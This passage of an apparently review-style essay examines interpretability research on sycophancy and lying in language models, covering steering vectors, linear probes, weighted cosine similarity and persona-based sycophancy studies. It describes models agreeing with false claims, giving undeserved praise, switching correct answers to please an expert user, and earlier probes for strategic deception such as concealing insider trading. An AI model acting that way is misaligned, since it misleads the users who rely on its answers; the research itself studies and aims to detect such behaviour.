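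Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Steering towards it raised them by 2.9 and 0.1 points. Averaging over these two tests, the researchers report that the steered behaviour moved about 26 times as much as the other. But genuine agreement was rare to begin with. The first test removed roughly 110 sycophantic agreements and 5 genuine ones, which are proportional falls of about 9% and 3%, a ratio nearer 3 than 26. Five replies are too few to say which ratio is the better guide. Steering towards genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. In all these tests, the other behaviour moved slightly in the same direction as the steered one. A partly shared readiness to agree would produce this, but so could chance.

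The effects were also small. Even at a steering strength of 32, compared with 4 in the controlled tests, the model still went along with misinformation in 45% of cases. The praise direction changed neither kind of agreement by more than 0.2 points. This fits the idea that praise is separate from agreement, but the benchmark contained no praise, so it could not test whether the agreement directions leave praise unchanged.

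### Why one sycophancy vector still works

Earlier researchers' success with single "sycophancy" vectors seems to be a problem for the view that sycophancy has several mechanisms. Vennemeyer and colleagues respond with a theoretical result from Nora Belrose, who showed that a difference in means still overlaps with each underlying feature even if the labels combine several of them.

Suppose that flattery lies along (3, 0) and sycophantic agreement along (0, 4). A researcher who labels both "sycophantic" and uses equal numbers of each gets their average, (1.5, 2). This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the flattery direction and 0.8 with the agreement direction, so steering along it changes both behaviours. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about whether one mechanism or two produce these behaviours.

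Steering may also change behaviours that nobody wanted to change. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, measured this side effect in Llama-3-8B. He gave the model both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations, for example "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". He counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, which it did on seven topics. He then steered the model with the difference between its average activations when disagreeing and when agreeing, without separating different kinds of agreement.

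Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%. Agreement with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by only 14%, although the model had agreed with both kinds of statement equally often before steering. Buchan also found that the activations behind the two kinds of agreement occupied different regions, which overlapped much less than random halves of the same data would. But the steering direction was equally close to both. He concludes that it suppressed agreement in general, and he suspects that agreement about cats and dogs fell further because the model's opinions on them were weaker. His result supports Vennemeyer and colleagues' warning about crude fixes for sycophancy.

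### Sycophantic agreement and its look-alike

Vennemeyer and colleagues were somewhat surprised that sycophantic and genuine agreement separated so sharply, since the replies can read exactly alike. This is their most striking result, but it does not show that sycophancy itself has parts. Only the separation of sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise bears on that question.

It is also unclear what the model distinguishes when it separates the two kinds of agreement. Both replies repeat the user's claim, but one is true and the other is false. A model could tell them apart by tracking whether a reply agrees with the user and whether it is true, without any signal for deference.

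The arithmetic of difference in means shows that such a model could produce the published cosines. Let the first number in a tiny model's activations be 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and let the second be 1 if the reply is true and −1 if it is false. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, −1) and genuine agreement (1, 1). The two kinds of disagreement are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Subtracting the average of the other three cells from each gives these directions:

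sycophantic agreement: (4/3, −4/3)

genuine agreement: (4/3, 4/3)

The cosine between the two directions is 0. If the model does not yet represent whether the reply is true, the second number is 0 everywhere, both directions become (4/3, 0), and the cosine is 1. If the model represents truth at half strength, as 0.5 and −0.5, the cosine is 0.6. In Qwen3-30B the measured cosine fell from 0.99 to 0.6 to 0.07 in successively deeper layers, as it would if the model began with one agreement signal and gradually added a truth signal.

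Steering could look selective for the same reason. Adding (4/3, −4/3) pushes the tiny model towards agreeing and towards saying something false. Both pushes favour agreement when the user's claim is false, but agreeing with a true claim means saying something true, so the pushes then roughly cancel and genuine agreement stays about the same.

None of this shows that Qwen3-30B works this way. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty, and some evidence points away from the simple account. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it. It found limited overlap between its sycophancy direction and "truthful" directions from earlier research, so something besides truth may well be involved. But it used smaller models and a different form of sycophancy.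 A direct test would check whether the direction for sycophantic agreement responds just as strongly to false statements that nobody had asked the model to agree with. If it did, it would be tracking falsehood rather than deference.

### Praise without a look-alike

The separation between agreement and praise is the one that matters, and the evidence for it is better in some ways. The directions were nearly at right angles from the start, and the steering could have shown a connection if there was one. However, it is unclear what the praise direction represents. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement, but not undeserved praise with deserved praise. The praise examples were all excessive, and the comparison replies had lukewarm praise or none. A direction calculated from these examples would pick out compliments in general, including deserved ones.

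They did this because they wanted categories that nobody could dispute. A sum has a correct answer, but whether praise is deserved depends on human judgement. As a result, however, the experiment compares unlike things. "Sycophantic agreement" means agreement in the wrong circumstances, while "sycophantic praise", as measured, may simply mean praise. If so, the experiment shows that complimenting someone is a different act from repeating a false sum. This is worth knowing, but few people would have doubted it, and it would be true even if the same wish to please the user, or whatever plays that role in a model, caused both.

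*Sycophantic Praise*, the follow-up by the same group, takes up the question of what is deserved. It scores a reply by

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

where P is the amount of praise in the reply and W is the amount that the situation warrants. W rises with the gap between how good the user's contribution is and how good one would expect it to be from that person. A five-year-old who solves a sum earns warm praise, and an engineer who solves it earns little. Two of the paper's authors labelled 1,000 replies as excessive or not to set the scale. Against judgements held back from that process, the score reached an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.851 for simply measuring how much praise there was.

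The follow-up examines only what models write, but its results complicate the earlier experiment. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose about 200-fold from the least to the most deserving tenth of cases, from 0.04 to 8.12, but the praise the model gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The three other models in the study also praised within a narrow range. This suggests that models may have no separate process for undeserved praise. They could have one habit of praising, which people call sycophantic when the user hasn't earned it.

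The earlier paper's compliments are also about the user or the user's question, while the models in the follow-up mostly overrated something the user had produced, such as an argument or an answer. Telling people that their argument is strong is much closer to agreeing with them than calling them brilliant is. The two directions might have overlapped more if Vennemeyer and colleagues had inserted praise for the user's work, but nobody has reported that test.

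Excessive praise is also more common in some subjects than in others. Human annotators found it in none of GPT-5.4's replies about economics, 2.8% of those about school mathematics and 49.6% of those about moral questions. If sycophantic agreement is concentrated in different subjects, that would help to meet Craver's condition for splitting an activity. Testing this would require measuring sycophantic agreement on the same moral questions, which rarely have the agreed answers that the grid depends on. The earlier experiment also added praise to examples about sums and simple facts, where models seldom praise excessively.

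*Sycophantic Praise*, which splits sycophancy, later treats praise and social sycophancy as expressions of one underlying tendency to flatter and affirm. The main difference is that praise is explicit and social sycophancy is implicit. Social sycophancy includes validating users' feelings and accepting their view of a situation. The paper still treats agreement as separate, citing the earlier experiment.

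The evidence for joining the two is thin. Existing measures of social sycophancy predicted the annotators' judgements of excessive praise with an AUROC of 0.763, which is well above chance but leaves much unexplained, and nobody in either study looked for the shared tendency inside a model. Vennemeyer and colleagues left validation out of their experiment to compare agreement and praise cleanly, so they did not measure a direction for the behaviour that the follow-up's claim concerns.

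### One kind of signal, read in one place

The 2025 study uses only linear methods, which find directions and add or subtract them. Suppose a model first computes that the user wants approval, and this result then produces one push towards compliments and another towards agreement. The two pushes could be at right angles in the later layers despite their common origin. A linear comparison of the pushes would correctly find that they are distinct but would not reveal that origin. To find it, a researcher would have to examine the earlier computations and intervene on them.

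The measurements also come only from the residual stream, which may not be the best place to control sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues trained linear probes on several parts of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and the probes on the residual stream were up to 99.6% accurate. Yet steering there raised the model's accuracy after the user expressed doubt only from 42.6% to 46.9%, while steering a small set of attention heads raised it to 53.6%. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.0% with steering in the residual stream and to 49.3% with steering in attention heads. A comparison in attention heads might divide sycophantic agreement and praise differently, or not at all.

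The timing of the measurement also matters. Vennemeyer and colleagues read the activations after the reply was complete, when the false sum or the compliment was already written. The unsteered models almost never gave such replies to these questions, so the activations come largely from models processing sycophantic text that somebody else had written. Aamir and Bin Adil (*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, 2026) looked at the moment just before the model replies. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged the answers with lines such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively.

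A difference-in-means direction was a poor predictor of when this would happen. On questions that Aamir and Bin Adil had not used to calculate it, its AUROC was at best 0.58 on Qwen and 0.55 on Llama, and for Llama this was no better than a direction calculated from shuffled labels. Earlier scores of 0.81 in a small pilot on Qwen and 0.71 on Llama came from testing the direction on the same questions used to calculate it. The method itself was working, since it perfectly detected whether the user had challenged the answer at all.

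Overfitting of this kind is unlikely to explain the results of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who had thousands of examples, included a random-label baseline and measured steering on held-out prompts. Their models were also at least several times larger. Still, nobody has shown that their directions exist before a model begins a sycophantic reply, which is when a mechanism for producing one would have to act. The steering results partly address this gap, because adding the direction changed what the models went on to write.

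### How the word widened

Sycophancy divides so easily into several things partly because researchers have kept adding to its definition. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* collects definitions from five dictionaries, which describe a sycophant as someone who flatters powerful people, insincerely and for personal gain. None of them includes agreeing with a false claim. According to Ye and colleagues, early writers on AI safety often kept the idea of a motive, but the first experiments, in 2022 and 2023, measured whether a model repeated its user's stated views, and most researchers then stopped assuming any motive. Others added biased feedback and copying the user's mistakes, and later the protection of the user's self-image. One recent classification treats sycophancy as a type of deception.

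Flattery is part of the ordinary meaning of "sycophancy", while agreement was added mainly through research. On this reading, Vennemeyer and colleagues separated the ordinary sense of the word from the sense used in research. This supports the comparison with jade, a single name for two minerals, but it also makes the finding less of a discovery about language models. If people group behaviours together for reasons of history and convenience, we should expect separate processes to produce them.

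The experiment also covers only a small part of the classification by Ye and colleagues. They sort sycophantic behaviours by whether the behaviour concerns the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person, and by whether the model is explicit about it. A further division on each side makes eight cells. The experiment covers two, explicit agreement with a checkable claim and explicit praise. It omits opinions, emotional validation and everything implicit, such as choosing evidence that suits the user. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement about facts with agreement about opinions, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes forms of sycophancy by the reason for the agreement, such as seeking approval or avoiding conflict.

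Some support for splitting sycophancy into several kinds comes from outside the Cincinnati group. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent understanding of "AI sycophancy". It recommends plainer terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that do not ask people how a reply strikes them. Ye and colleagues, including Vennemeyer, report that people's impressions of sycophancy fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The first two roughly match the distinction Vennemeyer and colleagues drew between agreement and praise, but they are based on people's reactions instead of a model's activations.

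Experts also agree more than they seem to about what counts as sycophantic. The reliability of a single rater was only 0.184, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, but the reliability of the average ranking of the 24 behaviours was 0.960. Giving up a correct answer under pressure ranked highest, and unwarranted praise also scored high. The experts therefore see both of the behaviours that Vennemeyer and colleagues separated as clear cases of sycophancy, and any theory on which the two have nothing in common has to explain why.

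One possible answer is a common cause in training. Of the 106 experts, 88.7% agreed that sycophancy comes mainly from training on human preferences, in which a model learns to produce replies that people rate highly. If people rate both compliments and agreement highly, the same training could strengthen two separate processes. Vennemeyer and colleagues cannot tell whether this happened, because they tested only models already trained to follow instructions, not base models, the versions that exist before that stage.

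## The case that a split reveals species of one kind

Types of lying or sycophancy might be related in the way petrol and diesel engines are, with a separate direction for each type and something else that unites them. Two studies from 2026 looked for both the separate directions and what unites them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues) examined truth and lying, and *Gotta Catch them all* (Shreyans Jain, Alexandra Yost and Amirali Abdullah) examined three forms of sycophancy.

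Ying and colleagues started from conflicting results. Some earlier probes separated true statements from false ones on new topics, and even detected strategic deception. Others failed outside their training examples, and the researchers who trained them concluded that models have several distinct notions of truth. Ying and colleagues think neither result settles whether models have one notion of truth or several. A probe trained on one type of statement may miss a direction that works for every type, because a narrower direction did just as well in training, and a probe that transfers well does not rule out directions that work for only one type. They propose that a model contains a spectrum of directions, with every degree of generality from very broad to very narrow.

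### Five types of truth and two unusual lies

Their main dataset covers five types of truth. "A triangle has three sides" is a definitional truth, "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is an empirical one, and "Peter Pan can fly" is a fictional one. Logical truths follow by inference, and the ethical examples concern whether an action is wrong. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 600 true claims and 600 false versions for each type except the ethical, whose 4,000 examples come from an older dataset. Some false versions add "not", while others change a number or a name, so a probe can't succeed just by spotting "not". The researchers entered each claim as the model's reply to a request such as "Please tell me a fact", then recorded the residual stream. The model did not generate these replies, so the false ones are closer to false statements than to lies.

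The model generated the sycophantic lies itself. The researchers first asked it multiple-choice science and mathematics questions and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert user, such as a mathematician with a doctorate from Berkeley, who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. In the comparison case, the user preferred the answer that the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe has to distinguish agreement that contradicts the model's earlier answer from agreement that matches it. This is nearly the contrast between sycophantic and genuine agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied with scripted replies. Llama-3.3-70B lied on 8.5% of the questions, and less often when it was confident.

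In the other set, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, each example gives an instruction to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and then a true or false statement. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers label the true statements as lies. This label is doubtful because, under the definition that Cooney and colleagues use, a lie has to be false. A character who was supposed to be dishonest but says something true is at most disobeying the instruction. The set helps test whether a probe follows the truth or the user's expectations, but a good lie detector need not pass it.

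### Where the probes transferred

In their main tests, Ying and colleagues trained a linear probe on each dataset using activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. They chose that layer because probes transferred well there among the truth types. Every probe reached an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of example. The probes also transferred well among the five truth types, and the one trained on definitional claims reached 0.99 on empirical claims. They had mixed results on earlier tests of goal-directed deception, such as concealing insider trading. They scored about 0.55, close to chance, on the sycophantic lies and the expectation-inverted set.

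Transfer in the opposite direction was also poor. The probe trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitional claims, and the probe trained on expectation-inverted examples scored about 0.28 on the truth types. Reversing the second probe's ranking would give about 0.72, well above 0.5, so it had picked up something about literal truth. It ranked the statements backwards because its training labels were inverted.

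The probes' failure on sycophantic lies also counts against the idea that a model separates sycophantic from genuine agreement only by tracking agreement and truth. Ying and colleagues repeated their test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Every sycophantic reply was then false and every comparison reply true, so a truth probe should have told them apart, but the probes still failed. The format may partly explain this, since the replies name a lettered option instead of stating a fact.

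A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as a probe trained on that dataset alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that domain-general directions exist and that the narrower probes had missed them. However, a joint probe can also succeed by adding up unrelated cues. Transfer among the truth types is better evidence of something shared, because a probe trained only on definitions can't have learned a cue found only in fiction. The case for one kind is therefore much stronger for the five types of truth than for truth and sycophantic lying together.

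Even the five types may share something other than truth. One model wrote most of the claims by one procedure, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious patterns. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until the researcher knows how well the input text alone predicts the answer. He rechecked four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, against this baseline. Some of their claims held, but the input text alone largely accounted for others. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about geography, science or history transferred perfectly to the other two subjects in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the probes may have learned the surface structure of the replies.

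Transfer also has limits among factual statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it transferred to negated statements and to pairs of statements joined by "and", but it did badly when the model had to count how many cities on a list were in a given country. Training on harder examples did not solve this. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Ying and colleagues varied the type of truth but not the difficulty, so their five types may belong together only for statements that a model can check without several steps.

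### A cosine that predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine similarity between their probes was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with nearly perfect transfer, such as definitional and empirical truth. A researcher who looked only at the cosines would have reported a split that the transfer scores contradict.

The reason is that activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers in its residual stream, but in these data the activations effectively varied along fewer than 100 dimensions. A probe can have large weights in the other dimensions without much effect on its scores. The ordinary cosine counts those weights as much as any others. Ying and colleagues therefore used a weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

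cos_Σ(a, b) = (aᵀΣb) / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose a tiny model represents each reply with two independent numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.01. One probe has the direction (1, 5) and another has (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25) / 26, or about −0.92, so they seem nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine, which weights each number by its variance, is (100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25), or about 0.995. The second number barely changes from one reply to the next, so the two probes rank replies almost identically.

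Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted the transfer score with an R² of 0.98, meaning that a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation. The R² for the ordinary cosine was 0.56. In simulations with five data distributions, the R² stayed above 0.95 for the weighted cosine but fell as low as 0.01 for the ordinary one.

Ying and colleagues leave the theoretical reason for this close fit to future work, but the formula explains part of it. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on those data, any probe with strongly correlated scores must also do well. The weighted cosine therefore nearly restates the transfer result and is not independent evidence for it.

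The finding is still a reason to be cautious about low cosines, including those that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported for agreement and praise. Their directions were differences in means, which should put little weight on numbers that hardly vary, so the problem is probably smaller for them. They also had evidence from detection and steering. Recalculating their cosines with the weighting would be an easy check.

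### Peeling off general and specific directions

To show that directions of different generality exist together, Ying and colleagues extracted them one after another in four steps:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together and keep its direction.
2. Project that direction out of the activations and train another probe on what remains. Repeating this gives several general directions, all at right angles to each other.
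3. Do the same for smaller groups of datasets that still have something in common, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
4. Project out everything found so far, then train probes on one dataset at a time. Their directions are the domain-specific ones.

The first general direction separated true from false, or honest from deceptive, with accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. Each domain-specific direction was accurate on its own dataset and near chance on the others. Much of that narrowness comes from the procedure, which had already removed anything that worked on several datasets. The more interesting result is that some accurate directions remained after that step.

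It is unclear how many shared directions the researchers had to remove first. Their main text gives 14 (five for all the datasets, then three and six for smaller groups), but one figure caption lists 22 and another mentions 21. The exact number doesn't affect the pattern, but it does affect any estimate of how much the datasets share.

To look for directions of intermediate generality, the researchers used a different method, LEACE, which erases all the linear information that predicts truth in one chosen type. They then trained new probes on the altered activations. Probes for the erased type fell to chance accuracy, while probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own examples. These other probes now transferred well to some types and failed completely on others, depending on which type the researchers had erased. If each type depended only on one general direction, erasing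 one type would have affected all of them equally.

This experiment also shows that no type needs the general direction for its truth to be detected. The general direction works for every type, so erasing one type must have disabled it for that type. Yet the remaining types lost nothing on their own examples. When Ying and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of the overlaps to their results, it assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six datasets, rather than to one direction common to all or to directions specific to one. This pattern is more like one of Boyd's clusters than like petrol and diesel engines, though the overlaps alone do not identify the mechanism that Boyd's account requires.

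The arrangement may not be unique to one model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared truth directions for different categories of statement in fourteen small models. The directions were arranged similarly relative to one another in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correcting for measurement reliability. The pattern was absent at the embedding layer, where a model first turns tokens into numbers. Two models trained from scratch, without learning from another model's outputs, ranked above the families that had learned that way, so a shared ancestor model is an unlikely explanation. The models may still have learned the arrangement from similar text.

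### Steering with the general direction made answers worse

The general direction could be what unites the types of truth. If so, changing it should change how truthfully the model answers. Ying and colleagues tested this in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

d = log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

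where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer. They then added a direction at layer 15 and recorded the change in d.

The domain-specific directions raised d by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. This means the domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model was already confident and right, and very small where it initially preferred the wrong answer. The domain-specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but raised the wrong one more.

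These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues note that steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. The test also favoured the specific directions, because many of them came from datasets of plain facts and the test questions were about plain facts too. The direction for sycophantic lying did even worse than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with whatever distinguishes sycophantic lies. A fairer test would steer with the general direction and measure its effect on sycophantic lies, role-played lies and factual errors together.

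They also suggest that a general direction may be a sum, or superposition, of specific ones, and that only the specific ones may influence what the model writes. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering. It would also be a poor candidate for what makes truth one kind, because it would only list the species, like "either jadeite or nephrite". This explanation fits the joint probe well but fits the transfer among the five truth types less well, since a probe trained on one type had no other types to add in.

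### Before and after chat training

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base versions, which Vennemeyer and colleagues had not tested. In the base version of Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on the four non-ethical types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat version they scored 0.62. The fall was from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model, and a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. (These probes had a stronger penalty on large weights than the earlier ones, so the 0.62 is not directly comparable with the 0.55.)

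The result suggests that sycophantic lying was already partly separate from other falsehood and that later training widened the gap. This would fit the view that they are species of one kind that have grown apart, but a base-model score of 0.74 is too low to show that they were ever one kind. The result is also less stable in two Qwen models, where the gap appeared only when the researchers used the stronger of two penalties.

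Ying and colleagues suggest that this reorganization may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their evidence does not establish this, because it concerns only how easily a probe for factual truth can detect sycophantic lies, and a lie can become harder to detect without becoming more frequent. Training might also have changed how the model processes a user's biography, or any conversation, and separately made the model more sycophantic.

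### Three personas that all give way

Jain, Yost and Abdullah looked for species of sycophancy that differ in why someone might give way. They wrote three persona prompts for Google's Gemma-2-9B, using traits from HEXACO, a psychological model of personality. One persona wants harmony and keeps people happy, one uses charm to win approval, and one is anxious and yields to avoid conflict. A fourth, neutral persona answers honestly. They gave each persona the same 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager who wants approval for a misleading report. They say the persona names are only convenient labels, not claims that the model feels warmth or fear.

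They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The situation dominated these activations so strongly that the activations for two personas in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. To isolate the effect of each persona, they subtracted the neutral persona's activations for the same situation.

From layer 14, the earliest that Jain and colleagues recorded, linear probes identified the persona perfectly. The persona was much harder to identify from the replies alone. GPT-4o-mini was given a reply and asked which of five personas, including a strictly honest control, had produced it. It was right 57.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Jain and colleagues conclude that the probed model produces similar behaviour in internally distinct ways.

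This compares two different tasks. The probe read activations from a model that had just processed a description of the persona, while the judges saw only the replies. Garg's argument about baselines applies here, because anyone who could read the prompt would also have identified the persona every time. Perfect separation shows that the activations contain information about the instructions, but it doesn't show that the model has three mechanisms for giving way.

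Jain and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote 80 scenarios without a persona prompt, 20 for each form of sycophancy and 20 neutral. A probe trained on these scenarios separated the three forms with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18, against 33.3% for guessing, and with 100% accuracy at layer 22. This rules out the persona prompt as the only source of the separation. But each form had a different trigger, as the table shows, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting whether a scenario involved an angry person, a sad person or a chance of promotion. The researchers acknowledge that regularities in the situation text may explain the separation. A classifier trained on the text of the scenarios would show how much of the separation those regularities explain.

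| | Harmony-seeking | Approval-seeking | Conflict-avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger in the scenarios without personas** | A vulnerable person who wants reassurance | A chance of status or reward | A hostile person who may retaliate |
| **Replies that GPT-4o-mini identified correctly** | 48.6% | 72.0% | 18.7% |
| **Share of the behavioural shift recovered by adding eight directions** | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
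| **Highest necessity score in any recorded layer, for 32 directions** | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.044 |

The persona probes also transferred poorly to these scenarios. Applied directly, they were right 35% of the time at layer 18, which is about chance. The persona prompts had shifted all the activations by a constant amount, and correcting for this raised accuracy to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. The average directions for the same form in the two settings had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.12. So the model's representations of a persona told to avoid conflict and of a scenario containing an angry person overlap somewhat, but not a great deal.

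### A shared direction and mostly shared heads

The evidence that the three forms of sycophancy belong to one kind comes from what they have in common. Jain and colleagues compared the main directions in which each persona moved the activations away from neutral. The leading directions were almost parallel across the three personas and accounted for about 40% of the movement. The personas differed in directions along which the activations moved less. A single sycophancy vector would therefore mostly capture what the forms share, which would explain why it can change behaviour without separating them.

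But the common part may come from the prompts. All three personas are high in HEXACO's "flexibility" trait, which the researchers chose to represent a general willingness to accommodate, and all three prompts describe someone who readily adjusts a stated position. The neutral prompt describes someone who keeps their own view when they think it is correct. Comparing three instructions to give way with one instruction not to would probably produce a shared direction in any model that follows instructions. Jain and colleagues present the shared trait as a prediction that their results confirmed, but because they wrote that trait into all three prompts, we would expect the same result whether or not sycophancy is one kind.

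According to the detailed results, all three forms also use a largely overlapping set of attention heads, although the abstract says they "rely on distinct attention circuitry". The researchers switched off each of 96 heads in turn. For 26 of them, this disrupted the harmony-seeking persona at least one and a half times as much as the other two, but no head was selective for approval-seeking or conflict-avoidance. Switching off the ten most important heads together caused only 1.6% to 4.4% of the disruption caused by removing a whole layer's output. The detailed results are more reliable than the abstract, and they give more support to the view that the three forms belong to a single shared kind.

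Genadi and colleagues also linked sycophancy to particular heads in Gemma-3. The heads whose activations best revealed sycophancy attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's disagreement. Heads that respond to disagreement could plausibly be shared by several forms of sycophancy. But Genadi and colleagues used a different model and studied only one form, so their results can't show whether the same heads are involved in all three personas.

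### Enough to produce a behaviour, but not needed for it

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary when the model has other ways to produce the behaviour. Jain and colleagues tested both. To test sufficiency, they added each form's eight main directions to the model while it ran with the neutral persona. For approval-seeking, this recovered 98% of the difference between neutral and approval-seeking behaviour. The averages for the other two forms were 86% and 40%, but these are weak evidence because the results varied widely between situations, with standard deviations above 200 percentage points.

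For necessity, they removed the directions while the model ran with the sycophantic persona and calculated

necessity = (D_removed − D_random) / (D_layer − D_random)

Each D measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. D_removed is the change after removing the form's directions, D_random is the change after removing the same number of random directions, and D_layer is the change after deleting the layer's whole output. A score of 1 would mean the form's directions carry everything the layer contributes, and a score of 0 would mean they matter no more than random ones. No form scored above 0.07, even with a different method of finding the directions.

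Jain and colleagues infer that the model encodes each form redundantly, so that other parts of the network make up for what they removed. This is plausible, but their scale compares each removal with deleting a layer's entire output, which makes a low score likely anyway. Deleting the entire output damages everything the model was doing there, including its grammar, so the loss of one persona's influence could look small by comparison even if it were complete. Comparing the removal with the difference between sycophantic and neutral replies would be a better test of necessity.

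In the sufficiency result, adding a form's eight main directions may have produced sycophancy in general along with that form, because those eight include the directions that all three forms share. The first direction alone recovered about 36% of the shift for approval-seeking. Jain and colleagues have not yet shown that they can steer the model from one form to another, so the evidence that the three forms are distinct still comes mainly from probes.

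### How the two candidates for a genus fare

A genus needs a feature that all its members share, that other things lack, and that explains how the members behave. Both studies come closest to meeting the first condition. The general truth directions work on every dataset, and the three personas move the activations in a common direction. But the researchers may have introduced these common elements by training one probe on all the labels together or by writing the same trait into three prompts. The transfer among the five truth types avoids this problem, and the overlap in attention heads is less affected by it because the prompts specify traits, not heads. Even so, the shared heads may be responding to a common willingness to accommodate.

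Neither study closely tested the second condition. A direction for lying should not activate when a model makes an honest mistake, but Ying and colleagues contrasted true and false claims without testing falsehoods that the model itself accepts. The genus they found could be false statements in general, of which lies are only some. The equivalent test for sycophancy would use a persona who is accommodating for good reasons, such as a mediator or a considerate host. If the shared direction activated as strongly for that persona, it would represent agreeableness, and suppressing it would also suppress ordinary tact.

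The third condition matters most, but the results on it are the weakest. The general truth direction made factual answers slightly worse, on a test that favored the alternatives. For sycophancy, adding directions worked as intended but removing them had little effect, and Jain and colleagues did not isolate the shared direction in either case. They plan further steering experiments to move the model between forms of sycophancy, which would test the species. Testing the genus would require steering with the shared direction alone and checking whether harmony-seeking, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding replies all change while a polite correction of the user's mistake stays the same.

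## The case that lying probes fail because of how they are trained

A probe may miss a new type of lie because it learned to detect something other than lying from its training examples. A probe learns to use whatever separates the lies from the honest replies in its training data, and the two usually differ in several ways at once. The lies may follow a different prompt, break an instruction or be less likely as text. A probe that relies on one of these differences will fail wherever the difference is missing, even if all lies share a common representation in the model.

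In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that such probes misclassified the negations of statements from their own training data. This can happen in a tiny model where the first number in the activations is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 2 if the city and country in the statement belong together and −2 if they don't.

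| Statement | True or false | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) |

The difference in means for the two plain statements is (2, 4). It gives the true negated statement a score of −6 and the false negated statement a score of 6, which is backwards. With all four statements, the difference in means is (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly.

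Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler argued in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) that real models are somewhat like this. Truth takes up a two-dimensional subspace of the activations, with one direction for truth in general and another that reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained on both plain and negated statements can find the general direction. More varied training data thus fixed a failure that could have been mistaken for evidence that the model represents plain and negated truths separately.

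In 2024, J. Levy examined a popular type of honesty detector and concluded that it mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Several later lie detectors have the same fault, which may come from how developers train them.

### The instruction-pair probe

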